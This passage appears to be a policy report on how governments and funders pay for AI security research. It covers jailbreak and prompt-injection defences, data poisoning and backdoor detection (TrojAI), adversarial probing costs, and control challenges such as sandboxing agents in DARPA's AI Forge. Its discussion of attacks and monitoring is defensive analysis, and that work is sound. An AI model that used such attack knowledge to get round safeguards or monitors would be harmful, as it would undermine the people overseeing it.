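Nobody yet knows how to build an agent that can safely handle any request in a stranger's email, so that problem clearly needs research. The problem in FAR.AI's test was different. Grok and Gemini fell to known techniques that Claude and GPT already resisted, and another university grant would not improve Grok's filters.

A government has other ways to get companies to use defences that already exist. It can refuse to buy systems that fail a standard, which works on companies that want its business, or endorse a voluntary standard, which works on those that care about their reputation. A law would also apply to the remaining companies, but it takes longer to pass and could keep requiring a test after it becomes outdated.

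| Problem | Is there a working defence? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives help with explosives after a known jailbreak | Yes, some competitors already block such attacks | Procurement rules, standards or law |
| An agent has to act on strangers' requests without obeying a malicious one | Not for open-ended tasks | Research |
| Someone retrains an open-weight model to stop refusing | Only in part, by filtering its training data | Research, and tests before release |
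| A good filter is too expensive or blocks too much harmless work | Yes, but companies have a reason not to use it | Research to improve it, then standards |

The last row shows how the remedies can work together. Anthropic's engineers made their classifiers so much cheaper to run that cost is no longer a good reason for rivals to go without them. A rule requiring classifiers would therefore be much less of a burden now than in early 2025, when it would have been a heavy one.

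### Importance, tractability and neglect

Funders often compare research directions on three criteria. Importance is how much harm a solution would prevent. Tractability is how much progress extra effort would bring. Neglect is how little other people are already spending, which matters because the first researchers on a problem usually take the most promising ideas. The three combine in one formula:

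*harm prevented per extra dollar = (harm prevented ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollars)*

The three parts measure importance, tractability and neglect, in that order. Suppose a complete solution would prevent $500 million of expected harm, and a 10% increase in resources would solve 1% of the problem, preventing $5 million of harm. If the field spends $10 million, the increase costs $1 million and prevents $5 of harm per dollar. If the field spends $100 million, the increase costs $10 million and prevents 50 cents of harm per dollar.

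Funders can rarely estimate these numbers with confidence, but the formula still helps by stopping them from funding a problem only because it is frightening or neglected. A direction may be neglected because experts have good reason to think it won't work.

The criteria often conflict. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) summarises an agenda that the security company wrote with the think tank RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The most cost-effective items were basic shared tools, such as assessment protocols and incident response practices. The most important items tended to need large partnerships with government or deep technical research, and many were also among the hardest to carry out.

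### What 53 experts recommended

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues carried out their survey for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew. Most of those invited had written papers that the organisers used as examples of the areas. Only 53 responded, between December 2024 and March 2025. About half were academics, and most of the others worked in industry or for nonprofits. Only one gave a government body as their main employer.

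The experts rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with two statements. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The organisers multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score out of 25. They did not ask how neglected the area was, but the tractability statement partly covers this, because extra money would make less difference in a crowded area.

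They ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both questions. The table shows some of the areas closest to the work on exploits.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 2 |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Cyber evaluations | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 5 |
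| Security of systems with several agents | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 8 |
| Defending against poisoning and backdoors | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 | 36 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 44 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 12.19 | 51 |
| Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 9.75 | 65 |

The experts generally ranked measuring and monitoring dangers above building defences. A funder who followed this ranking strictly would give jailbreak defences low priority.

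Only four people rated jailbreak defences. If one answer to each question had been two points higher, the area would have scored 15.94 and risen from 51st to about 21st. The top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities as models grow, had only three ratings for importance and four for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional and ask readers to treat them as one piece of evidence among many.

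The survey ratings also predate the layered safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2025, and AISI's findings on how much longer some systems took to break. Jailbreak defence has since proved more tractable than a score of 3.25 suggests, at least in biology, although developers with far more than $10 million did much of the work.

Multiplying the scores also lowers the ranking of work too big for a $10 million grant. Access control had one of the highest scores for importance but one of the lowest for tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that governments, which can offer larger sums for longer, fund such areas for that reason.

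### Asking specialists about their own field

Funders have strong reason to consult specialists, who know which ideas have already failed, but specialists also benefit when their field gets more money. All but one of the 53 experts named at least one direction as both important and tractable. This is encouraging, but it is also to be expected from people who have chosen to work on these problems. Because the answers were anonymous, the organisers could not check whether the experts had favoured their own research.

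The bias could also lower scores, since people who have spent years watching jailbreak defences fail may rate the area more harshly than outsiders would. Because different people rated different areas, a 4 from one group may mean the same as a 3 from another. No respondent saw the whole list and had to choose between, for example, jailbreaks and data centre security.

The ranking omits privacy and fairness because every area in those two categories received fewer than three ratings. This gap reflects who answered the survey, not how important the subjects are. A better survey would have each expert also rate some unfamiliar areas and make predictions that a funder could check later, such as what an adaptive attack will cost in two years.

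### Bringing funders and researchers together

In April 2026 the US National Academies held a two-day meeting in Washington at the request of the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research. According to the agenda in the National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* (2026), participants were to define AI security and discuss threat models on the first day, then discuss agents, ways of measuring security and, finally, research priorities on the second. This order makes sense because people who disagree about the attacker will also disagree about which defence to fund.

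The speakers came from universities, government laboratories and companies such as Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. One session covered how far established security principles, such as least privilege, could apply to AI. The official responsible for the foundation's AI funding strategy gave opening remarks, so the discussion had a direct link to a funder. However, the agenda lists questions without ranking research directions, and it doesn't include the participants' conclusions.

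The Paris Peace Forum's white paper of July 2026 has a narrower subject, research on how people could misuse AI for cyberattacks. The Forum wrote it with CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, after consulting researchers and funders in ten countries. The paper argues that the main problem is how funders distribute money, more than a shortage of it. That argument is somewhat at odds with the paper's prominent use of the 400-to-1 ratio.

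According to the white paper, AI safety funders and cybersecurity funders run separate programmes, and a proposal that combines the two subjects may suit neither. Researchers described work that research funders considered too applied and other funders considered too immature to put into practice. An American philanthropist said that five months between a call for proposals and payment was the best case. Citing AISI, the white paper notes that in early 2026 the length of cyber task that leading models could complete alone was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a threat model could be out of date before the researchers received any money.

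The white paper by the Paris Peace Forum and CeSIA (2026) suggests that funders test several changes, such as reserving money for high-risk proposals or having reviewers from different fields make one joint assessment. These experiments are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from other fields. The two organisations promised confidentiality to the people they consulted, which probably made the answers more candid but prevents readers from judging who would gain from the recommendations.

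The Paris Peace Forum planned to present the first version of a shared research roadmap at its annual meeting on 10 and 11 November (Paris Peace Forum, 2026). It also promised an AI-Cyber Threat Index at the same event (*Bridging the evidence gap on AI misuse in cyberspace*, Paris Peace Forum, 2026). No public account of what the Forum presented seems to have appeared by early December. Participants in separate talks in Paris that autumn backed independent public assessments of advanced models, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026), but that is a political commitment and not a research plan.

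### Comparing the results of two grants

Suppose a funder pays two teams to protect the same AI agent. The first team tests its defence on a fixed list of 200 attacks and reports that their success rate fell from 40% to 2%. The second hires attackers who adapt to its defence and reports that the average cost of a successful attack rose from $300 to $3,000.

The first result can easily look better. If each attempt costs $1, an attacker who picks from the list would spend $2.50 per success on average before the defence and $50 after it. That is a twentyfold increase, while the second team's was tenfold. But the funder can conclude only that the defence stops most of the attacks on the list. A new attack might still get through easily, as happened with Meta SecAlign.

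The funder can conclude from the second result that attackers with similar skills and tools now have to spend about ten times as much on average. The higher cost should deter people for whom a successful attack is worth $1,000, but not a group that expects to steal $1 million. Even with the higher average, about one attacker in ten will still succeed for $300 or less if every attempt has the same small chance of working.

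The number of searches matters too. If the second team ran one search before adding the defence and one after, luck would produce a rise of at least tenfold about 9% of the time, even if the defence were useless. With ten searches before and ten after, this would almost never happen. The funder should also ask both teams how many legitimate tasks the agent still completes, since either could have got its result by making the agent refuse more requests.

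If the second team ran enough searches and its agent is still useful, the funder has good reason to continue its grant. The first team's defence deserves an adaptive test, because it may be the better one and a fixed list of attacks can't show whether it is.

### How targets distort research

Suppose the funder had promised more money to any team that got its attack success rate below 5%. A team could reach the target by leaving difficult attacks off the list, training on the test prompts, using a lenient grader or making the model refuse more requests. Even honest researchers could do this, because each choice can seem reasonable on its own. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

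A target based on the cost of an attack is harder to manipulate, but it can still be manipulated. A team could inflate the measured cost by hiring inexperienced attackers or running the test through an expensive provider. Even an honest tester with too little computing power will stop early and make the system look stronger than it is.

Targets also affect which projects people propose. Researchers told the Paris Peace Forum that they adapt their plans to funders' priorities instead of the gaps they consider most serious, and that reviewers prefer predictable results and established methods. A team can predict that it will improve a benchmark score by a few points, but not whether a new kind of agent will withstand attackers, although knowing that would be much more useful.

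### Conditions that improve the evidence

A funder can reduce these problems by paying for good evidence about a defence, whether or not the defence works. The most useful grant condition is independent re-testing. The funder could hold back $100,000 of a $1 million grant to hire testers it chooses. The testers would start after the team had finished the defence, and would know exactly how it works. A team's own adaptive test cannot replace this, as Tramèr and colleagues found. For small grants, a funder could share one group of testers among many projects.

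The testers need working code, so the grant should require the team to release it. Some researchers will object that this helps attackers. For most defences, a good answer is Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even when attackers know how it works. The rule is a poor reason to release dangerous data or working jailbreaks, which the team should share only with vetted testers.

Paying attackers for each success, as OpenAI did when it tested GPT-5 Mini, gives them a reason to keep going after the easy ideas have failed. The funder should set the budget and the attackers' level of access in advance to match the threat model. It should also pay for a careful record of failed attempts, because nobody can calculate a success rate or a cost from the successes alone.

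Reports of failure matter for a similar reason. Suppose 20 teams try worthless defences, and each has a 5% chance of getting a good result by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one team will get such a result. If only that team publishes, readers will see one promising defence and none of the 19 failures. A funder can prevent this by having teams register their tests before they start, and by making the last payment depend on publishing the result, good or bad. Academic journals may not want a paper about a defence that failed, so the funder should accept a short public report with the code and the attack records.

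## Public programmes and what they pay for

American defence and intelligence agencies were paying for research on exploits years before ChatGPT came out. Two of their programmes have now finished.

### What GARD and TrojAI produced

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the American military. In 2019 it set up the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). To explain why, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car's software read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences worked only against particular attacks that researchers had defined in advance, and DARPA wanted defences that would stop broad categories of attack.

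GARD's most useful products were tools for testing. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists a virtual testbed, a software toolbox, a benchmark dataset and training materials, which are available to other researchers. These came from IBM, Google Research, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Two Six Technologies. The testbed, Armory, lets researchers test a defence against known attacks in a chosen scenario, then change the scenario and test again. It uses a library of attacks and defences that, according to DARPA (2021), others had started before GARD. GARD paid to improve the library.

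DARPA planned to wind GARD down in the 2024 fiscal year and had already passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, DefenseScoop (2024) reported. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built state-of-the-art defences, but the state of the art was poor. A year later, Rando and colleagues described the defence of image classifiers as still largely unsolved, so GARD did not achieve the guaranteed robustness it was named for. Armory made results easier to repeat, although its tests are static unless somebody writes a new attack for the defence being tested.

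IARPA, the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, ran a programme called TrojAI on finding backdoors in finished models. Research teams wrote detectors, and separate teams tested them on models with and without hidden triggers, so IARPA didn't have to rely on the research teams' reports about their own detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) lists testers from NIST, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The testers knew which models had backdoors because they had planted the triggers, but they couldn't tell from the results how well a detector would find kinds of backdoor they hadn't thought to plant.

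### From the AI Action Plan to AI Forge

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which made interpretability, control and robustness a federal research priority. Interpretability is the study of why a model behaves as it does, and control means keeping a system within the limits people set. The plan called for DARPA to lead a programme on all three, with help from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's testing centre, CAISI.

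At a workshop in January 2026, eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies agreed on which problems most needed work, according to DARPA. On 1 June, DARPA and NSF launched the programme, AI Forge, with a list of 15 challenges, five for each subject.

It took about 11 months to turn one sentence of policy into a list of research problems. At the pace AISI has estimated, the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone would have grown about fivefold in that time. DARPA plans to revise the list every six months, which should help keep it current.

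DARPA names no university researchers among the workshop's participants, although universities will do the work. Asking the companies was sensible because they know the newest systems best. But they also have an interest in which weaknesses get public attention, and academics broke many of the defences that developers had thought were sound.

The companies remain involved after the workshop. In *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026), the programme's manager describes a governing council led by DARPA, with NSF as co-lead. AI companies sit on a scientific advisory board and contribute computing power and credits for using their models. Marge justifies public funding by arguing that commercial developers aim for speed and usefulness, so "the market will not solve this organically". This argument is convincing for needs that few customers share, such as stopping an agent from moving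 information between levels of classification, but less so for prompt injection, which ordinary businesses also want fixed.

### The five robustness challenges

The first challenge is poisoned training data. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that all the data in a huge internet dataset is sound, so it wants models that can tolerate some poisoned data. Researchers could look for ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model, or for tests that reveal a backdoor even when nobody can find the documents that caused it. Taking a majority vote among separately trained models already limits the influence of suspect data, but it is too expensive for large language models. DARPA also asks researchers to state their threat model, including whether the attacker poisons the first stage of training or a later one.

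The second challenge is the adaptive attacker, especially an AI system that can send thousands of attempts a second. Suppose each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of working. At 1,000 attempts a second, the attacker would succeed in about 17 minutes on average. If the defender notices the probing and cuts off each account after 50 attempts, the attacker would need 20,000 accounts on average, which would cost $400,000 at $20 each. DARPA wants defences that respond to probing in this way and raise the attacker's costs without making the system unusable. It also wants researchers to test these defences against adaptive AI attackers.

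The third challenge concerns groups of agents. An attacker who takes over one agent can use it to feed false information to the rest. DARPA wants communication rules that still work when some participants are dishonest, and ways to find and isolate those participants. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1980s. They proved that, without measures such as digital signatures, a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if fewer than a third of its members are dishonest, so a group with two dishonest members needs at least seven in total. That result is less reassuring for AI agents, because an injection that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on the other copies too.

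The fourth challenge concerns systems that keep learning after release. If a spam filter learns from its users' corrections, for example, a spammer with enough accounts could gradually teach it to accept spam. Researchers would have to distinguish such manipulation from a genuine change in the data, and remove what a model learned from bad data without retraining it from scratch. DARPA has already decided that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. That may be right for a military system facing an enemy who changes tactics every week, but a bank or a hospital might do better to avoid the problem by retraining its model on checked data every few months.

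The fifth challenge is to measure robustness well enough for an official to decide whether a system is fit for use. DARPA asks for an agreed classification of attacks, common measures of performance under adaptive attack, and test environments that turn red-team findings into tests others can repeat. Progress on this challenge would help with the other four, because funders could then compare different teams' results.

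Some of the control challenges are also relevant to exploits. One is to build sandboxes that limit an agent's actions and the flow of information, much as CaMeL does. DARPA's main concern there is an agent with misaligned goals, but the same limits would also restrict an agent that an attacker had hijacked.

### Money and eligibility

AI Forge's total budget is unknown. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) gave a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more per project, with several awards expected each year. *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, gives a first-cycle limit of $1.5 million per project, covering salaries and overheads but not computing. Ten projects at that limit would cost $15 million plus computing, though each project's award might have to fund a whole team for a year.

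Researchers first submit a five-page summary. The governing council invites some of them to a pitch day, chooses the winners, and watches a demonstration of the results 12 months later. By early December 2026, neither DARPA nor NSF appeared to have announced any awards.

The submission rules will affect which ideas the council sees. GovSignals lists 129 participating institutions, and each may submit only one summary per cycle, on one challenge. A university with strong groups in both data poisoning and agent security must choose between them before outside experts read either proposal. With several awards a year and 15 challenges on the first list, some challenges may get no project.

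Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and other foreign researchers need approval before the pitch stage. The ETH Zürich researchers who helped break 12 language model defences could not have led a project from there. National laboratories and government-sponsored research centres are also ineligible, which excludes all four organisations that tested TrojAI's detectors. DARPA could still hire them as testers under a separate arrangement, which would make good use of their experience.

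The licensing rules are better designed. DARPA wants teams to share their work, preferably under a permissive open-source licence, so other researchers should be able to get the code and attack it. The published rules for applicants do not mention paying anyone to carry out these attacks. DARPA says it will judge the programme by its shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks as well as its new techniques. However, a demonstration for the governing council is weak evidence that a defence works.

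### The second cycle

GovSignals has since posted a revised list for the second cycle, with nine challenges in place of 15 and a fourth subject, assurance, which is about justifying continued trust in a system. Robustness now has two challenges:

- keeping a system working as intended while attackers adapt
- keeping AI secure and available during an attack or disruption, and restoring it afterwards

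The share of challenges about robustness has fallen from a third to just over a fifth. The two new ones are broader, so this doesn't necessarily mean less money, and a proposal on poisoned data might still fit under recovery from an attack. But neither title mentions training data, groups of agents or benchmarks, so a team that spent the summer preparing a proposal on one of those subjects must now work out whether it still qualifies. Frequent revision keeps a programme up to date, but it also favours researchers who can write a new proposal quickly over those who have worked on one hard problem for years.

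### What a national-security focus leaves out

AI Forge mainly aims to protect an operator from an enemy, whereas a jailbreaker is usually the operator's own customer. Research on detecting repeated probing would also help against jailbreaks, but none of the five original robustness challenges is specifically about stopping a chatbot from helping a customer make explosives, and none is about open-weight models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

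Military users are also easier to identify than the public. An agency knows who its analysts are and what work they do, so it can allow biology questions from its biologists. A chatbot company often can't tell a student from a criminal, so it has to weigh false refusals against dangerous answers. A defence that works well for the agency could block much of a student's coursework if a chatbot company used it.

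DARPA wants evidence that certification officials can check. A small organisation, such as an accountancy firm, has no such official and probably nobody to respond to alerts at night, so it needs an assistant that is already secure when delivered.

This is a reason to fund other work alongside AI Forge, not a strong objection to the programme. Data poisoning and adaptive attacks also threaten civilian systems, and open-source results would be available to everyone. DARPA expects the research to speed up adoption by industry and federal agencies. Still, a government that paid only for AI Forge would leave most of the work on jailbreaks to the companies that sell the models.

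### NSF's grants and CAISI's tests

NSF also funds work on exploits outside AI Forge. It has given Indiana University $1.18 million to look for vulnerabilities in open AI models that scientists use to speed up their research, according to Darth Sahara (2026), *Университет Индианы займётся поиском уязвимостей в открытых ИИ-моделях*, on the Russian technology site iXBT. This work covers one of the gaps AI Forge leaves, since the models are open and their users are civilian researchers. NSF has also made the first awards under CyberAICorps, a scholarship programme in AI and cybersecurity. These awards pay for training and education, so they don't belong in a total for defence research, but they could ease the shortage of people able to run a serious adaptive test.

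CAISI contributes mostly by testing systems and writing guidance. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include voluntary agreements with developers, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and security guidelines, but not research grants.

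The centre's published duties include looking for security vulnerabilities and backdoors in the systems of "adversaries", whereas its evaluations for American developers concentrate on what a model can do in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. In practice it has gone further, testing Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. A backdoor planted through poisoned web pages could end up in any country's models, so it would make sense to look for backdoors in American ones too.

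Recent work listed by NIST includes assessments of Chinese open-weight models and a joint exercise with the UK's AISI. The centre also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during purchasing. This could push companies to adopt existing defences, provided that a bad result can lose them the sale. The centre is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Anyone who scores the severity of a jailbreak needs such a measure.

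### How AISI chooses its research

AISI's own technical staff do much of its research. According to *Our Research Agenda*, AISI considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government body is best placed to work on it. The first two criteria are about importance, and the third is close to asking whether the work would happen anyway. None is about tractability, so AISI could in principle put a lot of effort into a problem that nobody can make progress on.

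AISI's six areas of risk are cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, effects on society, and manipulation of people. Exploits matter in several of these because a failed safeguard can make each kind of misuse easier. AISI shares its findings with governments, helps develop standards, and tests models for their developers. It keeps some of its methods and aims secret because the work is sensitive.

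In one test, for example, AISI worked with other government bodies to write questions asking for technical help with crimes, some openly harmful and others that could have had an innocent purpose. It reworded or repeated them to make a larger set, put them to several models, and had a language model sort the replies into refusals, insubstantial help and substantial help. AISI acknowledges that its tests of this kind had covered only text, measured only whether models complied, and used single requests without follow-up. A determined criminal would keep trying, so these results could make a model look safer than it is.

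To test how well models can carry out cyberattacks, AISI combines more than 80 automated tests with what it calls expert probing. Specialists in AI and security work with a model to find the most it can do and the least human help it needs. AISI introduced expert probing because automated tests alone often missed the upper limit of a model's abilities.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI also pays outside researchers. Its £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 and has four priorities, one of which is safeguards. AISI's *Grants* sets grants at £50,000 to £200,000, so the fund can support between 25 and 100 projects. How AISI has divided the money among the priorities is unknown, but an equal split would give safeguards £1.25 million, enough for six of the largest grants.

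The fund is open to universities and nonprofits in any country, subject to checks, which makes it much easier for foreign researchers to use than AI Forge. Applicants have to propose work that would not otherwise happen. That is the right condition, although AISI can't easily verify an applicant's claim to meet it.

AISI aims to process applications in roughly ten weeks, with up to four for the first stage, about two for a full application and four more for a decision. If it keeps to this timetable, it will be fast by the standards that funders described to the Paris Peace Forum. AISI pays monthly in arrears, against reports on milestones. This helps small groups that can't wait until the end of a project for their money, but they still have to cover the first month's salaries themselves.

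AISI can use milestones to check whether a team has done the work it promised, but not whether its defence withstands an attacker. A team that shows its own idea doesn't work could still meet every milestone, as it should. AISI could test the defence by having its own red-teamers attack it. At an assumed £100 an hour, 10% of a £200,000 grant would pay for 200 hours of testing. The institute's experts needed only about seven hours to break one of the better-defended systems they tested in 2025.

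### Larger British funds with other aims

The Alignment Project is much bigger than the Challenge Fund but mostly funds work on a different problem. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of around £450,000. Alignment research is meant to make AI systems do what people intend when nobody is attacking them. Some of it may help against exploits, for instance by improving how developers monitor agents, but counting the whole sum as spending on jailbreaks would greatly overstate that spending.

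The programme combines British public money with funding from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Australia's industry department, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Joint funding lets small national institutes support more research than they could alone. It also means that AI companies help fund research on their own products, which raises the questions of who selects the projects and whether researchers can publish results that embarrass a sponsor.

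AISI's earlier Systemic AI Safety Grants funded 20 projects on making society more resilient to AI in areas such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. This could include limiting the damage from an attack, but that was not the main aim.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, supports safety work that relies more on mathematics. The teams listed in *Funded projects* for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme include specialists in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets a written specification. If this succeeds for systems that people use, it could extend the kind of guarantees CaMeL offers to a wider range of behaviour. Public money suits this research because it could also fail entirely, and a company has little reason to take that risk.

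### Comparing the programmes

ARIA lists funding for Safeguarded AI and a related programme, Scaling Trust, as open. A new AI Forge call is expected about every six months, and universities that missed the first can apply to later ones. The Alignment Project and the systemic grants are closed, and AISI said another round like the Alignment Project's was unlikely in 2026. AISI gives no closing date for the Challenge Fund, so researchers should check that it is still taking applications before writing one.

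| Programme and funder | Amount | Period | Who set the priorities | Share for exploits | How the funder judges success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GARD (DARPA) | Unknown | 2019 to about 2024 | DARPA | All | Tests in realistic scenarios |
| TrojAI (IARPA) | Unknown | Final report January 2026 | IARPA | All, on backdoors | Tests by four separate organisations |
| AI Forge (DARPA and NSF) | Total unknown; up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | From 2026 | DARPA, NSF and CAISI, after a workshop with companies and agencies | 5 of 15 challenges, then 2 of 9; share of money unknown | Demonstration to the governing council |
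| Indiana University grant (NSF) | $1.18 million | Reported September 2026 | Unknown | All | Unknown |
| Challenge Fund (AISI) | £5 million | From March 2025 | AISI | One of four priorities; share of money unknown | Milestones and progress reports |
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | Over £27 million | First round 2025 | AISI and its partners | Unknown, probably small | Unknown |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (AISI) | Unknown | Closed; 20 projects | AISI | Unknown, probably small | Unknown |

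Adding up the amounts would give a meaningless total, and comparing them would not show whether the United States or Britain spends more on preventing exploits. Some cover a whole programme and others a single project, and the larger British sums mostly fund work on other problems. A total would also count some money twice, because ARIA runs its own programmes and helps to fund the Alignment Project.

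To make such a comparison, a ministry would need each funder to publish its awards by problem, with separate figures for jailbreaks, prompt injection, poisoning and tests. It would also need to know how much each funder spends on having outsiders attack the results. Judging by the testers it named, TrojAI is the only programme in the table that clearly included such attacks, and it dealt with a problem where testers could know the right answer in advance.
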